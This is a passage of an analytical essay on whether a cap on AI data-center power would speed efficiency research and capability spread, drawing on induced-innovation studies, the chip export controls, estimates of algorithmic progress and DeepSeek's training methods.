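These studies measure responses to prices, while a power cap limits a quantity. Popp and colleagues note that such limits fit the same theory if they raise a "shadow price", the amount a company would pay for one more unit of the limited resource. They add that companies plan research around the price they expect when the results are ready. A one-year pause like New York's therefore gives developers less reason to invest in efficiency than a cap they expect to last.

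The form of the rule also affects what people invent. Before 1990, US regulations required most new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90% of their sulfur dioxide. Inventors made the scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing the gas, because nobody gained from exceeding 90%. The 1990 Clean Air Act introduced tradable pollution permits, and Popp found that scrubber patents then fell but that the new scrubbers removed more of the gas. By analogy, a limit on megawatts would reward any method that saves power, while a rule requiring a particular cooling system would mostly produce cheaper versions of that system.

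### What a freed megawatt is worth

For most AI developers, electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. An H100 needs 1.5 kilowatts in total, which costs 15 cents an hour at an illustrative price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting the chip cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, so electricity accounted for about 6% of the price.

Estimates based on construction costs give electricity a similar share. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. That is roughly $55 billion per gigawatt, or $11 billion a year over five years. A gigawatt of electricity costs about $0.9 billion a year at the same tariff, or 7% of the total. If the tariff doubled, compute would cost only 6–7% more, so developers would have little reason to change their research.

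A hard limit on megawatts gives companies a much larger incentive to save power. A company at its limit that saves a megawatt can use it to run another 667 H100s, and it gains whatever those chips earn beyond their cost.

The chip shortage described earlier, when H100 rentals rose from $1.70 an hour to $2.35, gives a rough idea of how much a company could gain by saving electricity under a power cap. Suppose a cap caused the same rise, and that $1.70 just covers the full cost of supplying the chip, including 15 cents for electricity. The company already pays for the megawatt it has freed, so filling it with new chips costs $1.55 per chip-hour and brings in $2.35. The company gains 80 cents per chip-hour, compared with 15 cents if it had just used less electricity. In the extreme case where it already owns chips that it has no power to run, it gains the full $2.35.

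| Situation | Value of freeing a megawatt for a year | Implied price of electricity per kWh | Increase in energy-saving research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $0.9 million | $0.10 | none |
| No cap, tariff doubles | $1.8 million | $0.20 | 28% |
| Cap raises the rental price to $2.35 | $4.7 million | $0.53 | 81% |
| Cap leaves chips idle | $13.7 million | $1.57 | 165% |

The last column is only a rough guide because it applies Popp's elasticity, which comes from another industry. The price in the bottom row is also almost 16 times the normal tariff, a far bigger change than inventors faced in the 1970s. On the other hand, a frontier developer losing customers for lack of power might value a megawatt at more than the rental price of the chips that megawatt could run.

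These incentives apply to work that saves only electricity, such as better cooling or chips that do more operations per joule. A better algorithm also saves chips, so each chip-hour it saves was already worth $1.70 before the cap. The cap raises that value by 38%, to $2.35, which at the same elasticity leads to only about 12% more research on algorithms. A power cap would therefore push research mainly toward hardware and cooling. That weakens the case for faster spread, because a follower with power to spare gains little from more operations per joule.

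The results also have to reach followers. Popp estimates that the median energy patent saved industry $14.5 million in the long run, while companies spent about $2.25 million on research for each patent. Much of that benefit went to companies other than the inventor. But a company has to publish an invention to patent it, whereas an AI developer can keep a training method secret.

### The lesson of the chip controls

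The closest thing to an experiment on AI developers is the US ban on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022. After DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress because "scarcity fosters innovation". Companies with plenty of compute feel less pressure to use it well. DeepSeek's engineers could not simply add more of the best chips, so they focused on training efficiently.

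RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) disputes the idea that scarcity speeds up efficiency research. American companies also work to get more from a fixed budget, which has produced smaller models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Scarcity may encourage efficient methods, but it also limits the experiments that lead to them and the scale at which a company can use them. RAND adds that if having less compute led to better innovation, startups with few chips would lead the industry. This argument is weaker, because startups also lack money and researchers, and a company can have very efficient methods without having the best model. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* similarly describes algorithmic progress as a complement to more compute rather than a replacement for it.

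Publication data give the Brookings argument some support. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for six topics related to saving compute, such as compressing models and running them on small devices. After the 2022 controls, the number of contributions by authors at Chinese institutions rose relative to the number by authors at American ones.

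However, Jin and colleagues compare numbers of contributions rather than shares of each country's research, and Chinese AI publishing was growing quickly overall. Suppose each country produces 1,000 efficiency papers a quarter, and all AI research then grows by 50% in China and 20% in the United States. China would then produce 300 more efficiency papers a quarter than the United States, even if neither country had changed its priorities. Popp avoided this problem by using shares of all patents.

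It is also hard to say how scarce compute was for DeepSeek. RAND notes that the company had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls. It trained V3 on H800s, which matched the H100's computing performance. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first rules, and the United States did not ban it until October 2023. Brookings itself mentions a black market in chips and the possibility of renting compute abroad, and Rhodium Group reports widely varying estimates of how many chips DeepSeek had. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did call the chip embargo the company's main constraint, so compute was scarce to some degree.

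We can't observe what the same engineers would have done with more chips. DeepSeek-V3 appeared 26 months after the first US chip export controls. If AI researchers responded as slowly as the energy inventors Popp studied, only about a third of the controls' eventual effect would have arrived by then. AI research moves faster, but some of the efficiency work would probably have happened without the controls.

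The severity of the controls has also kept changing. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that the best restricted chips had 23.6 times the performance of chips that could be exported to China, and that proposed changes could shrink the gap to 3.54 times. A study of the controls' effects therefore has to account for several levels of scarcity.

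Even a clear result would be weak evidence about the effects of a power cap. A developer short of chips but with plenty of electricity tries to get more from every chip, including old ones, whereas one short of electricity would replace old chips with newer ones. The controls also restricted followers and left the American leaders free to expand, while the power cap considered here would mainly restrict the leaders.

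### The compute that research uses

Developers learn whether a method works by training models with it, and many attempts fail. RAND compares this to a chemist trying many mixtures before settling on a formula.

How much a power cap would slow this search depends on whether researchers can make up for missing compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on smaller models. Let C be the compute available for experiments and H the number of researchers, both relative to what the developer would have had without a cap. A standard production function with equal weights on the two is

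research output = [½ × C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × H.

In the earlier example, a cap cut the growth of compute from 3.2-fold a year to 1.4-fold. After two years the developer has 19% of the compute it would otherwise have had. If experiments get the same share of it as before, the formula gives:

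| σ | Researchers needed to make up the loss | Research output with 12% more researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 times as many | 56% of the level without a cap |
| 1 | 5.2 times as many | 46% |
| 0.5 | No number is enough | 33% |

The 12% is the increase in algorithmic research that Popp's elasticity implied above, and it falls far short of replacing the lost compute in any row. Even an 81% increase, the figure for energy-saving research, would bring output back to only about 80% when σ is 2. The equal weights are an assumption, and a lower weight on compute would reduce the losses. Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that only experimental compute matters would increase them, with output falling to 19%.

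A developer could protect its research by taking power from its other work. But if experiments had been using a fifth of its compute, after two years even its entire supply would be slightly less than they would have used without a cap. Most companies would probably accept some loss in experiments, training runs and service to customers.

Efficiency research could also continue through small experiments. Researchers with eight H100s could have developed about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and a cap on large sites would not stop such work. But a frontier developer still has to check that a new idea works at scale before using it in a large training run, and this is harder when power is short.

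AI systems that do the work of researchers also need compute, so automating research would not remove the limit. Under a cap, running more of them leaves less power for the experiments they design. Hiring people doesn't take power from experiments in this way, so a capped company might hire more researchers where a company with spare power would add AI systems.

A follower below the cap could keep expanding its own experiments. But it would learn less from the leaders, because they would have fewer new methods to publish or leak. Whether its overall progress slowed would depend on how much it had relied on their methods.

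### Signs of a response so far

AI companies say they are short of power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described AI as a power-limited industry, and Google's Sundar Pichai agrees, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. OpenAI's Sam Altman answered "Electrons" when asked what would do most to speed up the supply of compute.

These statements are about getting more electricity, and so is much of what the companies have done. Google has explored putting data centers in space. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* attributes the industry's behavior to "speed-to-power", or how soon a site can get the electricity to run its chips. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues that America has enough electricity but struggles to deliver it where companies need it. It puts the expected cost of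 the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at well over $40 billion. If a $40 billion campus loses its value evenly over five years, each month it sits finished but without power wastes about $670 million. A company facing such losses will pay a great deal for an earlier connection, and new efficiency research may arrive too late to help.

The Agents per Megawatt benchmark is also a sign of interest in efficiency. It gives chip designers a reason to compete on that measure, but it does not show that they have shifted researchers or money toward doing so.

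Chip design provides a longer record. Del Sozzo and colleagues examined Nvidia's data center chips from the mid-2000s through 2025. Computing performance at 16-bit precision, a number format common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while power consumption doubled about every 15 years and release prices about every five years. These rates imply that performance per watt grew by roughly 55% a year and performance per dollar by about 41%. The performance-per-watt figure is higher than Epoch AI's 40%, partly because the two groups cover different chips and measure performance differently.

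Energy efficiency was therefore improving quickly long before AI companies worried about grid connections, and an average over so many years does not isolate the effect of recent shortages. Faster improvement after power became scarce would be evidence of such an effect. Advertised gains can falsely suggest this acceleration, because Nvidia's newer chips also support smaller number formats, which allow more operations per second at lower precision. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that a measure mixing these formats makes progress look nearly twice as fast, and that designers cannot keep shrinking the formats forever. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, has doubled only about every 3.3 years, so a model that spends much of its time waiting for data gets less than the full gain.

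Data centers have also become much more efficient when no cap forced them to. Electricity demand from US data centers grew by 24% between 2005 and 2010, then held steady at less than 2% of national consumption through 2015, even as the use of computing spread. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* attributes this largely to better computing and cooling equipment. Operators evidently had enough other reasons to save power, which fits RAND's view that much efficiency work happens anyway.

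## Whether efficiency gains work for small developers

In the earlier calculations, the leader and the follower gained equally from better algorithms, usually threefold a year. In practice, the gain may depend on how much compute a developer has. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized training runs and 1.5-fold for small ones. At those rates, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need 6.2 years to reach the leader's present level, instead of 3.2. The leader's advantage would also grow by two-thirds every year, even under a power cap.

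### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers compare models for which they know three things: the training compute, the release date and some measure of capability. The simplest method is to pick a test score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and see how fast the required compute fell. The alternative is to fit an equation to many models at once. Ho and colleagues use

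capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the training methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of

e^(Δb/k)

Their averages are k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, which give a gain of about 6-fold a year. The result depends heavily on k, which they estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Using only Llama 2 gives 4-fold a year, while using only Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. A lower k makes compute look less useful, so the equation attributes more of the observed progress to better methods.

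The most widely used figure, about 3-fold a year, comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers 2012 to 2023. It includes only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI tried dozens of equations and found that the data fit a wide range of rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that two other estimates are close to this one. One is a guess of 4-fold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The other, from *The Price of Progress*, concerns the cost of running models rather than training them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

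Estimates are higher when they include post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of 10-fold a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety organization MIRI, has the highest figure. It applied the simple method to models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how it averaged the results for different scores.

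For the follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute and 1.4-fold annual hardware gains, the choice of estimate makes a large difference:

| What the estimate covers | Annual gain | Follower's wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 3.2 |
| Frontier models on a combined capability scale | 6-fold | 2.2 |
| All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 1.7 |
| Catching up with an existing level, median | 16-fold | 1.5 |
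| Catching up with an existing level, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.0 |

The last two rows measure something different from the others. MIRI distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Catch-up can be faster because a follower knows the goal is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. The catch-up rate is therefore more relevant to proliferation, but it is a poor guide to how fast a leader could advance without more compute.

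The 60-fold figure is also uncertain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates an annual gain of about 2-fold for one capability level and 30,000-fold for another. A commenter argued that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, inflated the figure because their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which made later models look efficient by comparison. Without those two, the weighted average fell to 44-fold, but the median was still 16-fold. The commenter also pointed out that newer models may be better tuned to the tests, and that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute for each answer. The post's overall estimate is 20-fold, with a range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

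All these methods estimate a single rate of efficiency improvement for developers of every size. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the rate could be faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they had too little data to check.

### Gains that grow with scale

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to match an old one. If the old method needs 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach some level of performance and the new one needs 10²⁰, the gain is 5. Researchers usually treat this gain as a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats it as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs C / f(C) FLOP to match the old method with C FLOP. If f(C) rises with C, large developers gain more than small ones.

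The researchers began with ablations, experiments that change or remove one component of a model to see how much it contributes. They measured how much compute each version of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer needed to reach the same loss. Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Normalizing before each block of calculations instead of after it gave a 1.87-fold gain in compute efficiency, while simplifying the normalization gave only a 1.09-fold gain. A better optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters during training, gave a 1.67-fold gain, a newer way of representing word order 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function 1.17-fold. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

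The team compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that language models mostly used before the Transformer. Multiplying these separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the team measured a 7.9-fold one. The paper compares this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in the Model T because the other parts were not designed for it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Adding published estimates for methods the team did not test brings the total to about 76-fold, while earlier research had put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

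To look for the missing gains, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and fitted the loss above the floor to a power law:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The Transformer's larger exponent means that its loss falls faster as compute grows. A Transformer without four improvements made after 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements helped about equally at every size. Setting the two formulas equal shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer:

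| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ | 9.1 × 10¹⁹ | 91 |
| 10²⁰ | 5.4 × 10²² | 540 |
| 10²² | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |

A leader with a hundred times a follower's compute gets about six times the follower's efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers. When both use LSTMs, the follower's loss above the floor is 36% higher than the leader's. After both switch to Transformers, both models improve, but the leader's improves more, and the follower's loss above the floor is then 53% higher.

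The other change that favored large budgets was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training data. Under an earlier rule from OpenAI, a developer with ten times the compute would make its model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla scaling laws showed that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. At the compute typical of notable models in 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP), this correction improved efficiency 3.7-fold. It was free to adopt, but developers training small models gained little from it because their split was already close to the right one.

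The paper extrapolates that the Transformer improved efficiency 352-fold at that scale, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. These multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the total gain would be only about 20-fold, less than hardware improved over a similar period.

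Some measured algorithmic progress may therefore be a side effect of growing compute. If developers invented nothing and just trained larger Transformers, with compute growing 4.1-fold a year, their algorithmic efficiency would still seem to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. It would not improve at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. If a power cap held compute growth to 1.4-fold a year, the apparent improvement over the LSTM would fall to roughly 13% a year.

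### How small is small

The finding rests on models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the most important numbers are extrapolations. Epoch AI notes that an earlier version of the paper used LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to draw conclusions about models trained on up to 10²³. Gains that depend on scale in small models might not do so in larger ones, or the reverse. The estimate of the total gain has already changed between versions of the paper. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put it at 6,930-fold in the version listed by the ICML conference. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, even if the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all these cases, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers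 and much less time on LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the difference.

The small runs in these experiments are also far smaller than any that a commercial follower would do. At 40% utilization, one H100 performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in about 25 seconds. The follower in the earlier examples has 1,000 H100s and could perform 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in nine hours. The paper estimates a 3,360-fold gain at that scale, so this follower already gets most of what the Transformer offers. The 1.5-fold annual rate is therefore too low for it, and better describes what a student or hobbyist would get from training a model from scratch.

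The experiments also leave out better training data, which Epoch AI suspects is behind much of the measured progress. Models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Better data may help small and large developers more evenly, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. A developer that cannot afford this would have to rely on public data or on the outputs of other companies' models.

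### Methods that need a large budget to work

A method can favor large developers and still help small ones. The Transformer, for example, beat the LSTM even in the smallest runs. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI (Josephson, 2025), draws a sharper distinction between compute-independent advances, which help at both small and large scales, and compute-dependent advances, which give little benefit, or even do harm, until the developer has a lot of compute.

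Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested several methods on a scaled-down GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold. One was FlashAttention, which speeds up attention calculations. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no training gain. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, and it became important only as models grew. Josephson uses published results to estimate the gain from the largest compute-dependent advances at 10- to 50-fold or more, and guesses that such advances account for about 99% of the historical total. Josephson also thinks DeepSeek-V3 owed most to compute-dependent methods.

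The 99% figure is doubtful because most of it comes from the Transformer and its derivatives, which Josephson classes as compute-dependent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the Transformer clearly benefited tiny models. A follower could have benefited from adopting it at any model size, though a leader would have gained more. Josephson also sorted the methods partly from the literature and did not test each one at several scales.

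Scale can also work against large developers. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A follower could still use a method that the leader had rejected for this reason. Nobody has counted how many useful methods are like this, and researchers at large companies have little reason to publish them.

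### Compute at the frontier, efficiency below it

Experiments on small models cannot show what happened in the industry. For that, the best evidence is the study of 809 language models by Mertens and colleagues, who fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the model's score on MMLU-Pro after correcting for guessing, and C is its training compute. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which suits scores that cannot exceed 100%. The period term stands for shared progress, the developer term for a company's own techniques, and the remainder for whatever is particular to one model.

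The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 30% to about 49%. Dividing any of the other terms by β and raising 10 to the result converts that term into an equivalent multiple of compute. For shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024, this gives 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5-fold. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the older estimates.

At the frontier, this was small compared with the growth in compute. The top score rose from 30% (Llama 2 70B) to 85% (GPT-4.5), an increase of 2.5 on the log-odds scale. Growth in compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company techniques 0.3, while the remainder subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models. In this equation, shared progress alone would have raised Llama 2's score only to about 47%. Compute explains 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of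 GPT-4.5's, which is the source of the 80–90% figure for the frontier.

By contrast, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell sharply. The first model in the data to reach 15%, from Google, took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. By the end of the period, an Nvidia model had done slightly better with about 2.5 × 10²¹, which is the 50-fold reduction among major developers mentioned earlier. At 40% utilization and the March 2026 rental price of $2.35 an hour, the cost of the final training run would fall from about $205,000 to $4,100. The reduction is about 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included, although the most efficient of several hundred models may have scored well partly because of luck or tuning for the test. Part of the 50-fold saving comes from company techniques that include using larger "teacher" models, whose own training compute does not count toward the total.

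Small developers benefited less from these techniques than major ones. Every major developer used compute more efficiently than the average small developer, by a factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 61 for Nvidia. Efficiency also varied within the same company, where models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, so even experienced teams often train inefficient models.

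The main equation assumes that shared progress is worth the same factor at every scale. Mertens and colleagues also ran separate regressions for the major developers' 61 larger and 61 smaller models, which allow a rough check. Converted in the same way, the results put shared progress at about 51-fold for the larger models and 1.7-fold for the smaller ones. This fits the idea that gains grow with scale, but each sample is small, and the estimate for the smaller models is too imprecise to rule out no progress.

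The data end in March 2025 and mostly concern one multiple-choice test. The researchers left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they could not measure the compute these models use when answering. Including them made frontier progress less dependent on scale, although compute was still the largest factor. A check on difficult mathematics problems gave similar results, with 11-fold shared progress and compute explaining about three-quarters of frontier performance. Much of the industry's later progress came from reasoning and agents, so compute's share of frontier progress may have changed.

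One study finds that efficiency gains favor large training runs, and the other finds the largest savings below the frontier. These findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares what a new method is worth to developers of different sizes. The 50-fold saving is the fall in the cost of reaching a level that the leaders had passed in January 2023. A leader can gain more from every new method while the cost of last year's abilities falls for everyone. Efficiency therefore does more to spread existing capabilities than to create new ones, and a power cap would slow the frontier more than it would slow this spread.

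### Whether a cap would redirect the search

If algorithms favor large scale by nature, followers will always get less from them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose the follower has 10 units of compute, the leader has 100, and A is 10. Their capabilities are 100 and 1,000. If A rises to 100, the leader's capability rises to 10,000 but the follower's does not change, because the follower lacks the compute to use the better algorithms.

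Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern. Developers expected to have far more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that would work well with it and had less reason to look for methods that made the best use of a fixed amount. If compute stopped growing for a long time, developers might look instead for methods that get more out of small training runs, as some academic labs already do. This is the directed technical change that Acemoglu described, applied to the scale of training instead of to energy.

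It is plausible that researchers improve efficiency most at the model sizes they work on, but nobody has tested this. Mertens and colleagues found that developers of smaller models tended to use compute more efficiently, which fits the idea. However, the relationship was not statistically significant, and it could also arise because experiments on small models take less compute.

A power cap might not shift leaders' research far enough toward small scales to help followers. The capped leader in the earlier examples can still train on 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would look for methods that work best at that size. It would lose interest in methods that help only at 10²⁸ FLOP, but it would have no particular reason to look for ones that suit the follower's 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A method that suits the leader's fixed compute budget could still be several times less useful to the follower. Leaders would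 turn to smaller scales mainly if the cap were strict enough to shrink their own training runs, or if they wanted small models that take little compute to serve. Leaders short of power have good reason to want such models, and the methods for training them would also suit a follower's compute budget.

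## What DeepSeek and later Chinese open-weight models show

The follower in the earlier examples, which has 1,000 H100s and can spend about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a training run, resembles a real developer. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about

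6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is less than 1% of EPRI's estimate for Grok 3, which xAI released two months later. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as two leading closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it scored lower on factual questions in English.

### How V3 saved compute

Most of the parameters in a Transformer are in its feed-forward networks, which process each token separately. In a "dense" model, every token uses all of these parameters. V3 is a sparse mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers have 256 small networks called experts, plus one that every token uses. A router scores the 256 experts for each token and picks the eight with the highest scores. V3 uses only about 5.5% of its parameters on any one token. A dense model of the same size, 671 billion parameters, would need 18 times the compute, though it would probably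 perform better.

The experts sit on different chips, so if the router favors a few of them, some chips are overloaded while others wait. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek gave each expert i an adjustable bias, bᵢ, and had the router pick the eight experts with the highest

sᵢ + bᵢ

where sᵢ is the expert's score for the token. After each training step, the bias falls slightly if the expert had too much work and rises if it had too little. It affects only which experts the router picks. The original score still determines how much weight each expert's output gets.

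The second method saves memory when the model is running. A model stores numbers for every earlier token in a key-value cache so that it can refer back to them. In long conversations, this cache can fill a chip's memory. V3's multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores a compressed version from which the model can recover what it needs. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that MLA shrinks the cache by up to 93.3%, which would let the same memory hold up to 15 times as many conversations.

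DeepSeek also did most of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This doubles a chip's theoretical speed, but 8 bits cover a narrow range of values. If one number in a large group is far bigger than the rest, scaling the group to fit it can round the small numbers to zero. So DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. Its H800 chips also lost precision when adding up long series of 8-bit products, with errors of nearly 2% in one test. DeepSeek fixed this by moving the partial sums to more precise circuits at regular intervals. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

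The last problem was communication between chips, because the H800 has slower links than the H100. Each token's data must travel to its experts and back, and V3's chips would otherwise have spent about as long on this as on computing. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, processes two pieces of the training data at once, so that the chips can compute on one while the other's data is in transit. Perfect overlap would halve the training time. DeepSeek also sent each token to at most four machines, because the network between machines was about a third as fast as the links inside them.

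A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B suggests that, of these methods, sparsity mattered most for training. Josephson reports that Llama's final run took 30.84 million H100-hours, about 11 times as many chip-hours as V3's. Llama is dense, so it uses all 405 billion parameters on every token, also about 11 times as many as V3 uses. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, so both companies got about the same number of operations per second from each chip, and sparsity accounts for nearly all of the difference in chip-hours. The 8-bit arithmetic and the communication design mainly let DeepSeek train a very sparse model on chips with slow links without losing speed.

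### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's widely quoted cost comes from multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The report states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning a cluster. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Renting them for a year at the same price would cost about $36 million, and V3's official training took only about 16% of a year. DeepSeek also improved V3's reasoning with outputs from one of its R1 models, and the table has no entry for training that model.

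The $5.6 million is therefore closer to what a follower would pay to repeat the run using the published methods than to what DeepSeek spent developing V3. The follower's cost is more relevant to proliferation. The follower would still need its own training data and engineers who could rebuild DeepSeek's software.

Electricity was a minor expense. If an H800 needs 1,500 watts in total, like an H100, the cluster drew about 3.1 megawatts and the whole run used about 4.2 million kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost roughly $420,000.

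### How R1 added reasoning

R1 has the same architecture as V3 but writes out a chain of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek trained this ability mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens the approaches that succeed. For mathematics and programming, software can check the answers.

The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts with each other:

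advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and four are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works best on a model that is already capable, which favors developers who can afford a large training run or download a model produced by one.

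### Whether V3 was ahead of the trend

V3 looks far ahead of the trend in algorithmic efficiency when compared with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. DeepSeek reports better results with about an eleventh of the chip time. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year, five months of progress should reduce the chip time needed by only a factor of 1.6.

But Llama is a poor comparison, because Meta chose a dense design years after Google had published GShard, a large sparse model. GPT-4o would be a better one. It came out about seven and a half months before V3, and efficiency gains of 3- to 6-fold a year would cut the required compute two- to threefold in that time. V3 was therefore ahead of the trend only if GPT-4o took more than about 7 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and OpenAI has not published that figure.

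Mertens and colleagues found that DeepSeek had a 2.3-fold advantage over small developers, the lowest of any major developer, which suggests a modest lead. That figure covers all of DeepSeek's models in the data, so V3 may have done better. Josephson quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that every frontier company regularly finds improvements of this kind, often worth about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. Amodei runs a competitor, but his claim is consistent with the findings of Mertens and colleagues. V3 was probably an unusually well-documented example of ordinary progress, and it was clearly ahead of what other open-weight developers had released.

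### Cheaper attention and bigger models

DeepSeek's next large savings were in running models on long texts. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one. In V3.2, a small component called an indexer quickly scores the earlier tokens, and the model applies full attention only to those with the highest scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how V4 combines this method with compression. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry, so a text of a million tokens has 250,000 entries. V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, examines the 1,024 most relevant. Other layers merge every 128 tokens and examine all of the roughly 7,800 resulting entries. At that length, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's compute per token and 10% of its cache, even though it uses more parameters.

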